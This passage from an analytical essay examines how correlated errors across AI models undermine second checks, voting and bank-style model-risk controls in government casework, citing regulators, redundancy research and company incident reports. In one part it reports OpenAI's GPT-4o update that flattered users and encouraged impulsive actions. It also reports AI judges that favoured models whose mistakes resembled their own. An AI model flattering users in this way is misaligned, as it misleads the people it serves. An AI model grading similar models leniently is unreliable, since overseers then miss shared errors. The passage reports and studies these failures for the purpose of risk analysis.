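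Such a reserve can't undo every harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the banking formula for expected loss to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. Both work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity. They prove that only prevention, not detection or reversal, can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action in time, but an operator can sometimes change that, for example if a bank holds large payments for an hour so that a reviewer has time to stop a wrong one.

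Supervisors also expect banks to manage model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes three practices that matter for correlated errors:

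- An inventory lists the models a bank uses or is developing, in enough detail to assess their risks both separately and together.
- Validation tests whether each model works as expected, normally before its first use. It includes comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- An assessment of aggregate risk looks for assumptions, data or methods that several models share and that could make them all fail at once.

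The last of these is a search for shared faults. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, unless they rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. By that definition, the division by 26 that caused the Robodebt errors would probably not count as a model. An operator who copied only the banks' approach to model risk could therefore miss the kind of fault behind most of the public scandals.

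The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has since partly filled the gap for AI. It announced the April guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and promised there to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks.

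In that document, the OCC (2026) advises examiners that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to add up their AI risks. This avoids duplicating existing controls. However, if the lending, fraud and customer service departments all use the same model, each may record its own risk without anyone estimating how likely all three are to fail together.

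The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has moved in a similar direction. In June 2026 it consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which proposed 12 non-binding practices. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* lists AI inventories among the steps they imply. In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that AI agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

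These practices address one institution at a time and leave out correlation between institutions. In an August letter mainly about cyberattacks, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had already said that AI agents could make markets more volatile if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or halt trading across a whole market, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering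 market meltdowns*.

Few financial firms yet give AI agents broad autonomy. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of firms that completed the full questionnaire did so, while 80% used agents to support decisions under human control and 46% let agents act within set limits, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements to study simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. In October, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

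A stress test works out what would happen in a specified bad year, so it doesn't need a reliable estimate of how often such years occur. For a new technology, this is a large advantage over Vasicek's formula. An agency could run a similar test by assuming that its system gets 10% of decisions wrong for a month, then checking whether the agency would notice, how quickly it could stop the system and whether it could correct the affected cases.

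### How far the comparison with casework goes

In markets, one firm's decisions change the conditions in which others decide. When a fund sells, the price falls for every other owner, and some then have to sell too. Most casework has no such link. If an agency wrongly refuses one person's pension, that error doesn't change the next applicant's chance of a wrong refusal, although a shared fault can affect both people.

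Vasicek's loan model is a better comparison for casework than the forced selling of August 2007. In the model, a common cause makes many loans default, but one default does not lead to another. Casework errors also lack this feedback, so they stop once someone removes the fault, whereas forced selling can continue after its original cause has gone. The loan model's smooth common factor fits less well, because the simpler shared-fault model describes coding mistakes better.

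Some casework does have feedback. Ross and colleagues offer medical billing as a possible application of their work, though they did not test it. Hospitals may use AI to claim as much as the rules allow, and insurers may use AI to reject claims. If hospitals' systems learn to exploit an unclear rule, insurers' systems may learn to reject more claims of that kind, including valid ones, and hospitals may then adapt again. A fraud detector that learns from its own past accusations could reinforce its errors in a similar way, because each false accusation would become an example of fraud in the next version's training data.

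Casework also lacks the quick signal of error that a market gives. In August 2007, the funds' managers knew within a day that they were losing money, and a lender learns of a default when the payments stop. A benefits agency that underpays people may only see its spending fall slightly, which looks like a saving, so it has to audit decisions to find its errors.

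## How correlated are the errors of current AI systems?

The calculations so far assumed values for the correlation between errors. Researchers have measured correlated errors in real AI systems, but the phrase covers four different comparisons, and each answers a different question about total harm:

| Errors compared | What the comparison helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model on the same input | Whether running the model again would reveal an error |
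| One model on different but similar inputs | How much one system's yearly total varies |
| Different models on the same input | Whether a second model would catch an error, and whether several organisations would wrong the same person |
| All users of one model after a change | How many cases a shared fault would make wrong |

A model may read every form correctly except one smudged form that it misreads on every run. Its errors on that form are perfectly correlated between runs, so running it again won't help. If another model misreads a random 1% of forms on each run, a second run would expose nearly all of its errors.

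Errors on similar inputs make the yearly total vary when the share of those inputs changes. Suppose a model wrongly decides every application from people with two employers. These applications form an error class, a set of inputs on which a system fails for the same reason. If they make up 0.1% of a million cases every year, the model makes about 1,000 errors a year, and its total is as steady as the scattered system's. If a change in the law increases their share to 5%, the total rises to 50,000. The correlation in the variance formula must therefore reflect changes in the mix of cases, which a fixed set of test questions can't measure. The shared-fault model instead requires two numbers about changes to the system: the yearly probability of a fault, q, and the fraction of cases it spoils, f.

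Most studies compare different models on the same input, partly because public leaderboards hold many models' answers to the same questions. These comparisons help an operator choose a second model to check the first, but they are little help in predicting how much one system's yearly number of errors will vary.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same answer. On Stanford's leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, this rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

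Using models from different companies reduced agreement only modestly. After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by about two percentage points on Stanford's leaderboard and seven on Hugging Face's. Accuracy mattered more on Stanford's, where Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

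These figures don't show how often two models are wrong together. Suppose each of two models gets 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and if they always fail together, both are wrong on 10%. In either case, they could give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. An operator who wants one model to check another needs to know the co-failure rate, written β, which is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong.

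For decisions with only two outcomes, how often two models agree when both are wrong can't show how correlated their errors are, because the rate is always 100%. If the right decision is to approve a claim, for example, two models that are both wrong must both have rejected it.

The 33% baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of wrong answers went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two models that chose independently would agree on about 59% of the questions they both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise agreement, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This might partly explain why accurate models agree more, since flawed questions would make up a larger share of their errors. Real cases also contain tempting mistakes, though, so errors shared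 for that reason can still do harm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that covers all questions instead of only joint errors. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for chance. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

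Error consistency is based on how often two models agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on a question. Two independent models with 10% error rates agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with 10% error rates are instead both wrong on 5% of questions, they are both right on 85% and agree on 90%. Their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. When two models have the same error rate, as here, error consistency equals ρ, the correlation between their 0/1 errors.

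The new measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. Suppose both models are always certain, each question has four options, and the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors. They give the same answer to 88% of questions, compared with 81.3% expected by chance, so CAPA is 0.36. This is lower than 0.44 because the models chose different wrong answers in the other 40% of their joint errors.

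Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which fits the leaderboard results. Joint errors can still become rarer, because each model makes fewer errors overall. For example, two models with 20% error rates and an error correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. But each model becomes a weaker check on the other, because it is right on 38% of the other's errors, down from 56%.

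Similar mistakes also distort measured error rates when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An operator who used an AI judge to estimate p would tend to miss the errors that the judge shares.

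### When errors share a target

Other studies correlate the sizes of errors, which can make models look more alike than they are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

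The contrast is much weaker than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast, and half of the events happen. The variance of each person's forecasts is 1/12, and the variance of the outcomes is 1/4. Only the outcome is common to both errors, so their correlation is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, which is almost as high as the AI models' correlation. The models forecast much better than random guessers, but the shared outcome raises the correlation between their errors too. The human range comes from a 2014 paper, and a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts for the same 568 questions.

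Spiro also compared human and AI errors. Even before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters' biases by topic had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. The models may have learned those biases from human writing, in which case a human reviewer may overlook some of the errors a model makes. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in 60 later questions. On questions that were open both before and after the launch, human forecasts shifted towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models, although the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated.

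In the third dataset of Kim and colleagues, which they also used to simulate hiring, twenty models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two average models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Measuring every model against the same hand ratings affects this correlation too, because if a researcher rated one CV too harshly, every model would seem too generous on it.

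Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), employees of the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, studied the question from an insurance perspective in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model on the same data to predict house prices in California. Errors were positively correlated for every pair of models, and strongly for some pairs. Here too, part of the correlation would exist with any models, because a house with a fine view that the data don't record will sell for more than all of them predict.

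Their other simulations compare ways of making models different. When eight otherwise identical house-price models each lacked a different input, their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Using different types of model sometimes reduced the correlation more. On a set of images, two networks designed for image recognition made similar errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among language models that Li and colleagues trained further on one set of financial news than among the image models, perhaps because language models have similar designs.

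These results are better evidence about which design choices matter than about the size of ρ in a real product. The researchers left their models less accurate than they could have been, to speed up the work and get more varied errors. For images and text they also used a different correlation coefficient, which an operator should not put into the variance formula.

### Do one model's errors cluster by topic?

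Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors occur "without any clustering around particular topics". They point out that a person who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, whereas a language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

This claim is compatible with the evidence of correlated errors, because it concerns how one model's errors are spread across topics, while that evidence concerns whether different models fail on the same questions. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions in each of ten subjects and, in each subject, both get the same ten questions wrong. Each model would then have the same error rate in every subject, even though the two models' errors were perfectly correlated.

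The claim about topics is doubtful. The essay offers no data for it, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists kinds of task on which leading systems still struggle, such as counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. Even if errors were spread evenly over broad subjects, they could cluster within one job. A benefits system handles the same few kinds of question all year, and one class of its errors might be confined to a single format of payslip.

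An operator can estimate the correlation between its own system's errors from regular audits. Suppose auditors check 10,000 random cases a month and find an average of 100 errors. If errors were independent, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about 10. If the standard deviation is actually 30, the variance formula gives a correlation of about 0.0008 between cases in the same month. A steady estimate would take several years of audits, and even those would miss any kind of fault that hadn't yet occurred.

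### Faults that reach many users at once

AI companies have published accounts of faults in their own services, which give some idea of how far a shared fault can reach and how long it can last:

| Fault | Share affected | Time to detection | Time until a fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests to Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | About 3 weeks | 30 days |
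| Over-agreeable GPT-4o update, 2025 | Not published | About 2 days after full release | About 4 days |
| Claude Code discarding its earlier reasoning, 2026 | Not published | Over a week | 15 days |
| Failed requests to Claude models, 2026 | About 10% of requests | 6 minutes | About 2 hours |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first fault, which was one of three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. Users complained early in the month, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A routine change on 29 August then sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

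The misrouting affected some users more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Suppose 10,000 people make 50 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted and get bad answers. If each request is routed independently, about 3,300 people get at least one bad answer, usually only one or two. If each person's requests all go to the same server, about 80 people get 50 bad answers each. Both patterns produce about 4,000 bad answers, but the second could ruin a whole project for those 80 people.

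The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted also varied widely by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An operator who sent some identical cases through both platforms might have noticed the difference.

Another bug, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could make a request fail once and succeed the next time. Repeating requests might have exposed it, even though all the failures had a single cause.

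The over-agreeable update was harder to detect from complaints, because many users liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025, recognised the problem by 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and all of them started from a single default personality. That figure doesn't show how many answers were harmful, since not every agreeable answer is wrong.

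Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, all in spring 2026. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to shorten waiting times, and the company reversed it on 7 April after complaints. The second was an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower scores on one evaluation by 3%. The third was a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

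Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff all missed that bug, so multiplying their individual miss rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that it would reach users. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models with enough context, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Customers who used the models directly through the company's API were unaffected, because all three changes were in the products built around the models.

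The last fault in the table was easy to see because requests failed outright. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that failures began at 17:23 UTC on 16 June and that the company posted a public notice six minutes later. At the published rates, an agency sending 100,000 requests a day would have had about 800 affected by this failure, and it could have sent them again. The misrouting would have affected about 19,000 of its requests by 29 August, before the fault got worse, and the agency would have had no list of them.

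Evidence from everyday use is scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and hard to assess. Company accounts cover only faults that someone noticed and the company chose to disclose, and they omit how many degraded answers were wrong, so they don't provide a value for f.

Two companies described three episodes of degraded quality between April 2025 and April 2026, which gives a rough lower bound on how often such faults occur. An operator therefore can't assume that a fault of this kind will occur only once in 1,000 years. If such a fault could push errors above the harm limit, the operator has to restrict how many cases it affects or how long it lasts.

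## Do second checks and votes lower the accuracy each model needs?

Suppose two models decide each yes-or-no case separately, and a person looks at any case on which they disagree. An error then gets through only if both models are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models that are each wrong on 1% of cases would both be wrong on only 0.01%, so a pair of ordinary models could replace one excellent model. Whether real pairs come close to this depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors on the same case.

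The chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their 0/1 errors. If both have error rate p:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.01% + 0.099%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure. The last column of the table gives the error rate each model needs if both may be wrong on at most ten cases in a million:

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong, if each is wrong on 1% | Required error rate for each model |
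|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0032 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.00001 |

A second model lowers the accuracy each one needs, but by much less than it would if their errors were independent. It catches a share d = (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the first model's errors, which can't exceed 1 − ρ however accurate both models become. At ρ = 0.1, it can therefore raise the allowable error rate at most tenfold, or by one nine. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, about 17,800 per million cases in the 1% example.

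### Shared causes in redundant equipment

Engineers first met this problem in hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in their lecture notes *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause can cancel the benefit of backup equipment. They trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

The simplest model, called the beta-factor model, assumes that a share c of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. (Engineers usually write this share as β, the letter already used for the co-failure rate.) The remaining failures are independent, so the chance that all N components fail is roughly:

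cp + [(1 − c)p]^N

If ten components each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ trials. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that all ten share, they all fail together once in 10,000 trials.

When failures are rare, c is almost equal to ρ. With c = 0.1 and p = 1%, two components both fail 0.108% of the time and three all fail 0.1% of the time, so adding a third barely reduces the chance that all of them fail. Engineers can estimate c for hardware from operating records, but such records are scarce for software.

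### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software doesn't wear out, so a backup copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the original. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification and taking the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

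*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every program on the same million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed.

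But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the shared faults didn't come from one university's teaching.

The published counts also allow a comparison of different ways to use the programs:

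| Arrangement | Wrong results per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 700 | 700 |
| Majority of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| Two programs that must agree | 13 | 0.4 |

These are averages over every possible choice of programs, counting a vote as wrong whenever at least two of the three programs failed. Voting made results about 19 times more reliable, but would have made them more than 600 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently. The average correlation that caused this shortfall was only about 0.02.

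Two programs that must agree let through fewer errors than three that vote, because any two of the three can be wrong together and outvote the correct one. However, the pair gives no answer on about 1,400 tests in a million. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that could tolerate this. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could land safely without it. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. An agency can do something similar if it can hold a disputed case without hurting the applicant, for example by continuing the existing payment.

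The experiment used one task, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused some of them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli object more generally that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment could justify the assumption of independence.

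### Why separate work produces shared errors

Some of the students' shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

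Eckhardt and Lee had turned this idea into a formula in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program gets a particular input wrong. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones, and its average over all inputs is p. Two separately written programs are both wrong on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs:

P(both wrong) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even programs whose developers had no contact fail together at a rate above p². Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each model independently gets 10% of the hard cases wrong and no easy cases wrong. Each model then has an error rate of 1%, but both are wrong on 0.1% of cases, ten times the 0.01% that p² gives.

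A third model of the same kind would cut this to 0.01%, since it gets 90% of the hard cases right. A third model helps much less if every model fails on the same cases, about 0.09% of the total, and errors elsewhere are independent. One model is then still wrong on 1% of cases and two are both wrong on 0.1%, but adding a third cuts the figure only to about 0.09%. Tests on pairs of models couldn't distinguish these two situations.

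Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that teams can do better by using deliberately different methods. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that two methods fail on an input, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods can be wrong together less often than if their errors were independent. If the hard tenth of cases for one method is easy for the other, the two are never wrong together. Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² can't be negative, a mixed pair is wrong together no more often than the average of the two same-method pairs. The benefit depends on different cases being hard for each method, which using different programmers or suppliers doesn't guarantee.

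### Thirteen votes at 5% error

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim for voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work for Lyzr, which sells AI agent software. Their system divides a job into small steps, gives each step to several cheap models and takes the majority answer. They say that when each model is wrong 5% of the time, using up to 13 votes reduces errors to 3.4 per million steps, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

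The calculation assumes independent errors. Thirteen votes give a wrong majority if seven or more are wrong, and adding up the binomial probabilities gives about one such case in a million. Call this figure P. For correlated errors the paper offers a second formula, in which all models share one result with probability ρ and are otherwise independent:

Error rate of the vote = (1 − ρ)P + ρp

Patel and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.08 between models from different families. Their formula then gives an error rate of 0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 0.004. This is about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the target.

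The same formula gives the highest correlation that a target t allows. Setting (1 − ρ)P + ρp equal to t and solving for ρ gives:

ρ = (t − P)/(p − P)

In errors per million, this is (3.4 − 1)/(50,000 − 1) for 13 votes, or about 0.00005. The paper instead uses p − t as the numerator, which gives one minus the correct answer, and it reports a tolerable correlation of about 0.99 for 11 votes. With 11 votes, no positive correlation is tolerable under this formula, because even independent models would make 5.8 errors per million, which is above the limit of 3.4.

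The figure of 4,000 is itself only one possibility, because the formula assumes a particular kind of dependence. All but the first row of this table have 13 models, a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.08:

| How the errors coincide | Wrong majorities per million |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 1 |
| Never more than six models wrong together | 0 |
| Beta-binomial | 1,900 |
| The paper's formula | 4,000 |
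| Exactly seven wrong whenever more than one is | 23,400 |

A very low error rate is therefore possible at this correlation, but only if large groups of models almost never fail together. We can't tell from the correlation how often they do.

The system also uses 13 votes only when the first five are divided. If errors on a yes-or-no step are independent, at least four of the first five votes would be wrong about 30 times in a million, and the system would accept the wrong answer without asking for more votes. Wrong answers to open questions may differ from each other, which makes them easier to outvote. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million in all three business uses they tested, but they acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that every model shares.

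### When every model is wrong

A vote can only choose among the answers it receives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this to set an upper limit on the accuracy of any system that picks one model's answer, whether by voting, by sending each question to the most suitable model, or by calling a stronger model when a weaker one's confidence is low. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

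Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine β once there are three or more models. In his example, three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. These error rates are possible if exactly two models fail on three-quarters of the questions and none fail on the rest, which makes β zero. They are also possible if exactly one model fails on three-quarters of the questions and all three fail on the rest, which makes β 25%.

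He then measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The best model scored 83.6%. Every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, which is β, so a perfect selector could have reached 94.8%. A Gaussian copula with one common factor, the method that banks used for loan defaults, predicted a β of 2.1%. Allowing a separate correlation for every pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two models, but the gap widened as the group grew, as would happen if no model could solve some of the problems.

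The 5.2% comes from only 17 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. It also doesn't estimate β for routine casework, because Chen deliberately chose hard problems.

Faulty answer keys, which mark correct answers as wrong, could explain some of the excess shared failures. The copula predicts about seven shared failures in 330 questions, so ten faulty keys would account for roughly the whole excess. This is only a rough estimate because removing those questions would also lower the prediction. Chen reports no audit of the mathematics answers. Grading can also go wrong in other ways. An earlier version of his software understated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

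His programming test is less open to this objection, because he kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on five of the 63 problems, or 7.9%, about three times the prediction. Bad answer keys therefore probably don't explain all of these shared failures, but five problems are too few to be sure.

The number of shared failures measured also depends on question format. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models chose the answer marked correct. When Chen removed the options and gave the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 he could fully grade. He concludes that open-ended questions produce more shared failures. Multiple choice can also hide shared failures, because some of the 52 models are likely to guess the right option, or the option that a faulty key marks as right. The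 comparison therefore can't rule out faulty keys as a cause of the shared failures. A panel of AI models graded the free answers, and the share of questions that all 18 models failed ranged from 3.8% to 24.1%, depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

An operator can investigate this by having an expert read every case where all its models were marked wrong. If the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. If they give different wrong answers, the case is probably hard.

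Even gains below the ceiling were hard to obtain. Chen tried every group of three from a smaller pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 2 to 10 percentage points below the group's best member, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When he matched models for accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. Voting therefore seems worthwhile mainly among models of similar quality.

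### Choosing a second check

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. On Chen's mixed set of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found a modest effect.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, then compressed the answers with a program similar to those that make zip files. Compressing two models' texts together saves more space when the texts share more patterns. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to discount similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

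Pairs of models whose texts shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 48% lower in the most different group of pairs than in the most similar group. Difference in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The average rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared wrong answers was only −0.22, so the measure is a weak predictor for any particular pair. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way improves a combined system, and Chen's proof implies that results for pairs aren't enough to determine how a larger group will fail.

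A less accurate check can catch more of a model's errors than a more accurate one if its own errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of cases. A second model with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.3 misses about 31% of the first model's errors. An independent check that is wrong on 10% of cases misses only 10% of them. It also raises about 99,000 false alarms per million cases, compared with 6,900 for the second model, so it suits work where rechecking a flagged case takes little effort.

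Calculations and database lookups make good second checks because they fail for different reasons than a language model does. Recalculating a payment catches arithmetic slips, and comparing a payslip with the employer's payroll record catches misread figures. Neither can detect that the model misunderstood the law, which is a large gap. A calculation also repeats any error in the rule it uses. In the Robodebt scheme, a second program that also averaged annual income would have confirmed every false debt, while a comparison with fortnightly payslips would have exposed them.

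A second model is more useful against a fault that affects only the first. In its bad year, the clustered system makes 100,000 errors in a million cases. If a bad update caused them, a model from another supplier that checked every case, with an independent 1% error rate, would miss only about 1,000, well within the earlier limit of 5,000. The share of cases on which the models disagree would also jump from 1% to about 11%, which should alert the operator within hours. The second model would neither catch the errors nor alert the operator if the fault lay in data that both models used.

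The experiments on rare errors found that people are poor at checking a long run of mostly correct decisions, but people can do things that no second model can, such as phoning an employer to ask about a missing payslip. They are also better suited to settling disagreements between models than to checking every decision, because errors are not rare among the cases in dispute. If two models are each wrong on 1% of cases, the first model is wrong in half of the cases on which they disagree.

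## What changes when many organisations rely on the same model?

The harm limits so far have each covered one organisation's decisions. Suppose 100 agencies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of breaking their limit. If they use unrelated systems, at least one agency breaks its limit in about one year in ten, but more than two almost never do in the same year. If they all use one model and its faults cause the bad years, all 100 agencies break their limits in one year out of 1,000, and none do in the other 999. Each agency's own risk is the same in both cases, so no agency could detect the difference from its own figures.

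Monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, also changes who bears the harm. If one organisation wrongly rejects a person, the others may reject her too. An insurer that covers many of these organisations may have to pay all of them in the same year.

### One chance instead of twenty

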